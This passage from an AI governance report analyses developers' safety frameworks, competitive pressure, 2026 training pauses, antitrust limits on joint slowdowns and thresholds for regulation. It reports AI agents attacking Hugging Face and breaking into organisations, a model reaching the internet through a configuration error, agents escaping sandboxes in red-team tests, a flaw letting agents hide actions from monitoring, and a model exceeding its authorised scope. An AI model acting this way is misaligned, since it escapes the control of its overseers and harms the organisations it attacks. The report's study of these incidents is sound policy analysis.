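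The change in starting point may matter more than the lost promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future protections and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If two equally advanced developers both followed the old approach, each would start with strong protections and have no reason to weaken them. If both followed the new approach, each would start with weaker protections and wait for the other to strengthen its own, so both would begin at the worse outcome of the stag hunt.

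Anthropic also raised one threshold just as its models approached it. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write a case for how it had made the risks acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was some of the work that crossing the old threshold would have required, but it no longer has to make the full case.

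By November 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that it had met the higher threshold too, based on what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy just before its share offering. Williams and Freund write that under version 3.0 of the policy, the company's main duty at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

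The roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of getting around its chemical and biological filters that would match everything outside participants had found in its bug bounties. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological filters between April and September. The work is useful and was finished early, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

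### Permission to follow a rival down

Other developers have given themselves similar latitude. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that existed by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic adopted its broad clause in October 2024, followed by Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. Amazon's much vaguer wording compares a model with "existing tools", which may or may not include rival models.

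OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with a high-risk capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

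As with marginal risk, the reasoning is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company's refusal prevents little. Williams and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that a company could apply it correctly. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold when it released the model, and it would know even less about a competitor's. A rival may also have secret protections. The terrorist may not know which model is the least protected, or may get more from two models together than from either alone.

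For some dangers, this reasoning fails even if the company has all the facts. Bad medical advice harms more people when more people use poorly protected models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues note that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety by arguing that another airline had killed more passengers.

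OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a new competitor's blocked 50%, for example, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be more protective. The least careful company would then set the standard for the others, but only if they used their clauses. Williams and colleagues don't report that any company had done so. The clauses therefore show that developers expected and prepared for competitive pressure on their standards, but not that they lowered them.

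Using a safeguard could also create a legal risk for the developer, because a company that has protected against a danger can hardly tell a court later that the danger was unforeseeable.

### How quickly good practice spread

Competition seems to have spread both safety frameworks and the clauses that weaken them. Anthropic says it hoped its policy would start a race to the top, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

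Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, seventeen months after Anthropic. They had promised at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024 to do so before the next summit, held in Paris that February. The timing suggests that they were responding more to a public deadline set with governments than to Anthropic's example. Meta's delay shows that a developer can compete for well over a year without copying its rivals' precautions, but it isn't evidence that Meta lowered a standard, since it had no framework to weaken.

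The count of thirteen frameworks also reveals little about how strict they are. But California, New York and the European Union have since made frameworks mandatory for some developers, so developers covered by those rules can no longer abandon them altogether. In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

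A dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 showed that a company in a competitive market can both lose and gain business by restricting how its models are used. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios reports that OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves wide room for military use. In the days after Anthropic's refusal, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart, which suggests that many ordinary customers liked the restriction.

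### Pauses and shelved releases in 2026

Developers delayed more work in the second half of 2026 than one would expect from a simple race to the bottom, though most of the delays came after something had gone wrong.

| When | What the company held back | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations |
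| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly in internal safety tests |
| Disclosed in September | Meta delayed its Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

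Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. But in September, another of its models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the training pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

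Eleven days is little time to spend finding such flaws, and OpenAI could have run the same exercise before the incident. Its failure to do so is some evidence that it neglected a quick precaution, although an oversight could explain this as well as competition could. The repairs may also be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

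OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint because it was prompted by a test result rather than a break-in. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. But the company also had a commercial reason to wait, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Another incident would also have been especially damaging after those of the summer.

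Anthropic's delay of its next model is the strongest case against the race argument. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. The company's policy does not seem to have required the delay, though version 3.1 had made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

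Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay could hurt a developer's competitive position. But investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had just listed on the stock market, and its shares were up 8% around the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). One rise in a newly listed share proves little, but if investors value caution, a developer gives up less by being careful than it does in the race models. The delay also followed a year of incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere, so even this decision may have been partly a response to them.

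These pauses show that developers can stop for days or weeks without losing their competitive position, but not what a developer would do if a rival was about to overtake it and a precaution would take a year. Version 3.0 was written for that situation.

### What the developers say they want

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single lab or company should decide the pace, and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the following week Amodei asked for binding regulation, with governments blocking or reversing the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards.

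Employees at AI companies also wrote a letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier". *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a personal blog post supporting the letter, attributes the speed of development to market competition and the companies' need to justify their valuations. Employees see more of the pressure inside a company than outsiders do. Many also own shares in their employer, so they would probably lose money if a slowdown hurt it.

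Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises the three steps in Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". First, outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to allow whatever its rivals did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where necessary. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, which Amodei admitted would be much harder.

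The other executives agreed to different things. Altman promised to let in evaluators on the same terms. Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about dangers inside the laboratory. Hassabis, who supported Amodei, had already warned that "race conditions" could drive reckless decisions. The exception was Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and cited Meta's own delay.

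These executives may want a common rule because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Amodei says almost exactly this in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. He calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The reasons for version 3.0 also fit this explanation.

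The other reading is that developers calling for a slowdown are seeking an advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning when he asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel of established companies and burden newcomers. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be, since Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

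Altman's support is evidence against the claim that the proposal only protects the leader, because freezing the companies' rankings would have hurt OpenAI if Anthropic was ahead. But his support is consistent with both companies wanting to keep newcomers out.

Actions that require a developer to sacrifice something are better evidence of its safety standards than statements. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a reply to a critic in which Amodei listed several such actions by Anthropic, including aggressive biological filters, a delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The critic pointed instead to version 3.0, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the draft bill that would rarely have let the government block a model. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples involved substantial sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations left the company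 little choice in several of them.

Both readings can be true, since a company may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone and still lobby for the version that suits it best. The November delay is evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic accepted the disadvantage alone. But the draft bill suggests self-interest, because a company that needed a common rule to escape the race would want one that could stop a dangerous model. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years when they could have pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

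### Why they can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei's second step could be illegal if the companies took it by themselves. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. If the leading developers agreed to release nothing for six months, customers would have to keep paying for older models, and no developer would need to worry that a better model was about to appear.

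A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court said the law doesn't let companies defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, though a court might be more lenient toward a narrow safety standard than toward a ban on price competition.

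Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter even legal cooperation. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the guidelines that year without replacing them. Also in 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits.

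The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have an arrangement for sharing safety information. Each company remains free to release what it likes, so customers lose little. Sharing incident reports is similar, unless the reports reveal prices or release plans. A joint pause carries the most risk because its purpose is to hold back products. Antitrust law doesn't stop one company from pausing by itself, so it can't explain why Anthropic dropped its own promise, though it does explain why Anthropic couldn't safely ask its rivals to make the same one.

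Felstead suggests that Congress could protect specified kinds of safety cooperation, as it already does for some joint research and information sharing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because executives who may lawfully meet to decide how fast to release models could easily discuss prices or ways to shut out a cheaper rival. Congress could limit that danger by exempting only shared tests and incident reports, and by having a regulator decide on any pause, since developers don't need to agree among themselves to wait if the law requires them all to.

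## Whether to regulate models, companies or uses

A law can impose duties on people who use AI, on whoever makes a model with certain properties, or on the companies that develop the most capable models. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account. A rule on uses would punish the scammer and might require the bank to check unusual transfers. A rule on models would require the developer to test the chatbot before release. A rule on companies would require the developer to manage the risks from all its work, including its use of models it never releases.

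### The case for regulating uses

Most law already regulates uses. Fraud is a crime whether or not a chatbot wrote the letter, and pen makers aren't prosecuted for fraud committed with their pens. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that AI should be no exception, because a model only turns numbers into other numbers and can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. The paper adds that the developer of a general-purpose model can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, any more than a computer manufacturer can.

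Howard thinks the only way to make such a model safe in itself would be to keep it from the public and sell restricted access. A few companies would then hold the full version of what may become the world's most powerful technology, and everyone else would have a strong reason to steal it. He would instead make people liable for harmful uses and require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also secure dangerous equipment, such as desktop machines that print DNA. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, also favour resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whichever model an attacker uses.

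Rules on uses can also avoid restricting harmless work. A strict standard for AI that prescribes drugs does not affect novelists, but delaying the underlying model affects them as well as hospitals.

But a badly drafted rule on uses can burden far more people than a rule on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to work or services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the ad. A rule about DNA printers would not have this effect, so the example is an argument only against broad rules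 on uses.

For catastrophic risks, the main weakness of regulating uses is that the user is often the wrong person to regulate. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone who intends mass murder. A hospital that uses a model can't detect, let alone remove, a hidden tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. The British government decided in 2022 to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and left the work to existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that ChatGPT's release a few months later raised doubts about whether that was enough. It recommends a separate regulator for the most advanced AI development, alongside updated laws on matters such as discrimination.

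Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do no harm unless someone uses them. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, before any customer had the model. Howard could reply that giving agents tools and a network connection is a use, even in a laboratory. That definition is reasonable, but a rule on uses would then have to cover what developers do before release, which is most of what his opponents want to regulate.

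### The case for regulating models

If a model can guide a novice through making a virus, every product built on it may offer the same help, and so will every copy after an open-weight release. The developer can test the model once, so that thousands of firms and millions of users don't each have to discover the danger themselves. A rule on models can also apply to developers of any size. American law similarly limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, whoever makes them.

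A model's abilities depend partly on how developers modify and use it. They combine models, retrain them and add scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is a weak model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

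It is also hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Requiring new tests after every small adjustment would keep developers testing constantly, but requiring them only after a complete retraining would let developers add a dangerous ability to an old model without testing it again.

Testing the model a developer sells would miss some dangers, because they don't come from any particular model. For example, a spy might steal a training method and use it to build a better model abroad, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the developer's agents.

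### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want the law to cover large developers and everything risky they do. They compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators can approve a pill as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a badly run bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The Federal Reserve, for example, gives extra scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Frontier developers resemble banks because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release.

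Under a rule that applied to companies rather than to individual models, a developer might have to report every three months on any dangerous ability it had found in the models it was training, storing or selling. It would also report major decisions between those dates. Because the rule would cover all of the developer's models, nobody would need to decide whether an update such as version 5.2 counted as a new one.

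*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that auditors examine a developer as a whole, because harm can arise from a model the developer uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so its support is not fully independent. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer's containment of its agents failed, and that containment depended on the company's computers and procedures as well as on the model.

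A company could try to escape such a rule by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each below the threshold. But banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that regulators would probably notice. Under a rule triggered by individual models, a developer can stay below the threshold more quietly, by training a model slightly less or arguing about which calculations count towards it.

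The stronger objection is that small companies can be dangerous too. Bommasani and colleagues, in the report that Governor Newsom commissioned, advise against ordinary measures of company size because DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, had built highly influential models. Such measures might also cover a huge retailer that was only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid covering such retailers by counting only spending on general-purpose AI research. They accept that their approach could miss dangerous small companies, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier.

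A law can cover companies based on the models they train and then regulate the companies' conduct, as California's SB 53 does. SB 53 covers developers that train a sufficiently large model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes dangers from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Such a law can therefore address a developer's internal use of its models without regulating every business that uses AI.

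### What training compute can and can't measure

Each law still needs a coverage threshold. These are the main ones that governments have adopted or considered.

| Measure | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act |
| Training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked; SB 53; the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress |
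| Training cost | $100 million for one model, as well as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed |
| Training cost | $100 million in total on frontier models | New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 |
| Annual revenue | $500 million | SB 53's main duties; the RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
| Annual revenue | $500 million from offering the AI systems that the bill covers | AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress |
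| Annual research spending | $1 billion | Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative proposal |
| Measured capability | No common figure | Developers' own safety frameworks |

Training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are a proxy for its danger. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before training and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. The owner of the data centre may also be able to check the figure. Outsiders may be able to check a test of a finished model by repeating it, but the result comes only after training.

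Better training methods weaken the connection between compute and ability. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a dangerous model that takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train today would take 10<sup>26</sup> in two years and fall below California's threshold in three, at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

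Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations even after such models have become ordinary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a compute threshold that rises over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But raising the threshold would exempt even more of the efficient models.

A different problem is that a model can perform better by using more computation when it answers, known as inference compute, without any increase in training compute. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Many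 copies of a small model can also work together, as some 1,200 agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews imposes a duty based on inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that measures of a model's potential should include inference compute, but it isn't obvious what a law should count. The total compute used by all customers mostly measures a model's popularity. Compute per task is more relevant to danger, but the customer often chooses it after the developer has released the model. A more practical remedy is to test models with as much thinking time as a determined attacker could buy.

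Even adding up training compute requires choices about what to count. Developers once used about 99% of it for pre-training, but by 2025 industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20%. SB 53 includes those later stages, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Legislators also have to decide whether to count failed runs and the compute used to generate training data with other models. If a developer uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations on a run that crashes and 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> on the one that succeeds, it exceeds California's threshold only if the crashed run counts.

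Developers might also spread one training run over many small data centres. *The Closing Window* warns that this could let someone train a dangerous model without using a large cluster that regulators monitor. The law would still cover a well-known company that did this, because the total compute would be the same. The danger is that a developer could hide its training from the regulator altogether.

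These faults are serious if crossing the compute threshold leads directly to a ban, but much less so if it leads to further review. The California report and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) both recommend using compute only as a first filter. The faults matter even less if the rule applies to companies rather than models. If training one model above 10<sup>26</sup> brought all of a developer's work under the law, OpenAI could not have avoided it by releasing a small model like o1-mini.

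The laws differ in how officials can correct the compute threshold. In the EU, officials can consider other evidence, including test results, energy use and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. A version of SB 1047 that a California State Assembly committee analysed would have let a new state agency set the threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the technology department only recommends changes. The EU's method is the most flexible, but developers have more difficulty knowing in advance whether the law will apply.

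### Cost, revenue and research spending

A threshold based on training cost approximates a developer's resources, so it exempts companies that couldn't afford to comply. It also covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves, a training run that cost $120 million costs $60 million and falls below a $100 million threshold. That helps small firms, but the model is as capable as before. SB 1047 also relied on developers to make a reasonable assessment of their own costs. The California report warns that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

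Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. It approximates a developer's ability to pay for compliance and, more loosely, how many people depend on its products, but it is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory can have billions from investors and no revenue because it has nothing to sell. A company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in one year stays below SB 53's threshold until the next, because the law uses the previous year's revenue.

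New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by its total spending on compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes an amended version that closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that legislators replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The change spares companies from following two different definitions, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything.

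A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year, so a fast-growing company wouldn't be exempt for a year. They expect this figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change less quickly than their models. Accountants would have to separate AI research from other work, which is harder than reading total revenue from a company's accounts. A $1 billion threshold would also exempt any developer that found a way to build a dangerous model while spending less than that.

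### Measured capability and acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra precautions, because a model's abilities are a better guide to risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself.

Capability is an awkward coverage threshold, though, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has built and tested it. It therefore can't determine which developers should take precautions during training. It also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Requiring every developer above a compute or spending threshold to run the tests would remove much of that incentive.

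The tests need updating as models improve, and a threshold can also be relative. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with progress without a new law, but it stops covering a model that can help make a virus once the model falls more than a year behind, even though the model is still dangerous. For specific dangers, the threshold should stay fixed until society's defences improve.

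A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Other industries use such limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

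Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. These thresholds limit harm to the public directly rather than through a technical proxy, and they let a regulator compare biological and cyber dangers in the same units. A company that has set a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Developers can also choose the cheapest way to stay below the limit, so the law doesn't commit them to precautions that may soon be obsolete.

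The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A developer could use that uncertainty to justify a conveniently low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step towards a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. That would make manipulation harder, but the assessors would still have no data about attacks that have never happened.

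People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey of industries and countries ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast implies about a 1 in 700 chance each year that AI kills a tenth of humanity, if progress is rapid. That is about 1,400 times the most permissive of those limits, for a vastly larger disaster. The choice of estimate would therefore matter far more than the choice of limit. A regulator that combined this forecast with a limit from another industry would have to stop frontier development, while one that accepted a developer's reassuring estimate might allow everything.

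If the risk limit applied to each model separately, a company with ten models could impose ten times as much risk as a company with one. This is another reason to assess risk across the whole company.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions for now, but not determine them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. This seems right, because a rough estimate of risk can show that a capability threshold is far too lenient, even if it can't show that a particular release is safe.

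### Four cases that test the thresholds

The table applies the thresholds to four cases. In the first, a small laboratory builds a model that is dangerous only in biology. In the second, a large company uses a powerful unreleased model for its own research. In the third, a developer trains a cheap model on a frontier model's answers, a method called distillation. In the fourth, someone downloads an open-weight frontier model and retrains it to remove its safeguards.

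| Threshold | Small biology laboratory | Unreleased model in a large company | Distilled model | Modified open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Missed | Covered, if duties begin before release | Usually missed | Covered only if the original training counts |
| Training cost of $100 million | Missed | Covered, if duties begin before release | Usually missed | Covered only if the original training counts |
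| Revenue of $500 million | Missed | Covered, if the company sells enough | Missed, unless a large company made it | Usually missed |
| Research spending of $1 billion | Missed | Covered | Missed, unless a large company made it | Usually missed |
| Measured capability | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered, if tests come before internal use | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered, if someone tests it |

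A risk threshold would give the same results as measured capability, with a less reliable measurement.

The small laboratory would escape SB 53 even if it used an enormous amount of compute, because the law applies only to models designed to do many kinds of task. Brundage and colleagues also leave specialized models out of their definition, but suggest that separate thresholds for particular dangers could include them. A regulator might require a biological test of any model trained on detailed data about dangerous viruses. Testing 1,000 laboratories a year at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, which would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe with 1.3 million deaths by about 1 in 650,000. The requirement would be much harder to justify if each test also delayed useful drug research by months.

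The large company is the easiest to cover with a rule on companies and the hardest to cover with a rule on customers' uses, because no customers use its model. A revenue test would cover it only if the law counted all of the company's revenue, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not do.

Distillation makes the compute used to train a model a less reliable guide to its abilities. New York's original RAISE Act tried to deal with this by counting a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. But a developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models to count as a large developer. A start-up that spent $6 million copying a frontier model's abilities would therefore not have counted as one, although the distillation rule would have stopped a large developer from using distillation to avoid the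 law.

### Open-weight models and a combined rule

When someone modifies an open-weight model, it is unclear who should have to follow the rules. Orrick's description of SB 53 implies that the original model's compute counts toward a modified copy's total, so the copy could still be a frontier model however little compute the changes took. But the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous and is very unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. The committee version of SB 1047 treated a retrained model as newly covered only if the retraining used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Retraining typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so for a model pre-trained with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, it would typically use less than a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold.

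The original developer is easier to find, but it has no control over the copies after release. Regulation should therefore apply before release, and testing should cover the version that an attacker could make from the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, outside experts reviewed its risk assessment, which included retraining the models to increase dangerous abilities. A law could require such a test and block the release only if the altered model crossed a capability threshold. Most open-weight models would remain free to use and change, which would address much of Howard's fear that safety rules will leave powerful AI to a few companies. Some of that fear would remain, since the most capable models might be the ones that stayed closed.

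Combining thresholds helps only if legislators join them in the right way. SB 53 joins compute and revenue with "and" for its main duties. That protects small companies, but the law then misses anything that either threshold would miss. Of the four cases, it reliably covers only the large company, and only if that company's revenue is high enough. Joining them with "or" covers more. A broader rule could apply to:

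- any company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research or has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for all its frontier work, including internal use;
- any model of any size that crosses a capability threshold for a specific catastrophic danger;
- any open-weight release by a covered company, or of a model trained on especially dangerous data, after tests of what an attacker could turn it into.

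In principle this covers all four cases, but in practice it would work best for the large company, whose spending and data centres are hard to hide. It would cover a distilled model if a large company made it or if someone discovered its dangerous abilities, and a small biology laboratory if the laboratory admitted what data it had used. A broad rule will also cover some harmless models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce this problem if the regulators had enough staff.

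The combined rule would still miss a laboratory that hides its work and an anonymous person who retrains a model released by a foreign developer. Reaching them would require controls on who may possess or run powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such controls would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They would rather invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models to defend it. The best measures for these cases are therefore close to those Howard proposed in 2023, such as securing the machines that print DNA, because they work even when nobody knows who has the model.

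## What guardrails require, from disclosure to power to stop development

A law can require the developers it covers to do anything from publishing a document to halting research. The table lists the main guardrails, from least to most restrictive.

| Guardrail | Where it applies | Main cost | Evidence that would justify it | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Staff time | A plausible danger that outsiders can't see | Gives rivals a little assurance |
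| Independent audits | Illinois' SB 315; the White House accord, voluntarily | Fees, staff time and a risk of leaks | Signs that developers overlook or hide faults | Gives rivals more assurance |
| Government testing | EU AI Act; voluntary in the United States | Weeks of delay if it comes before release | Laboratory results that show dangerous abilities | Small, unless failing has consequences |
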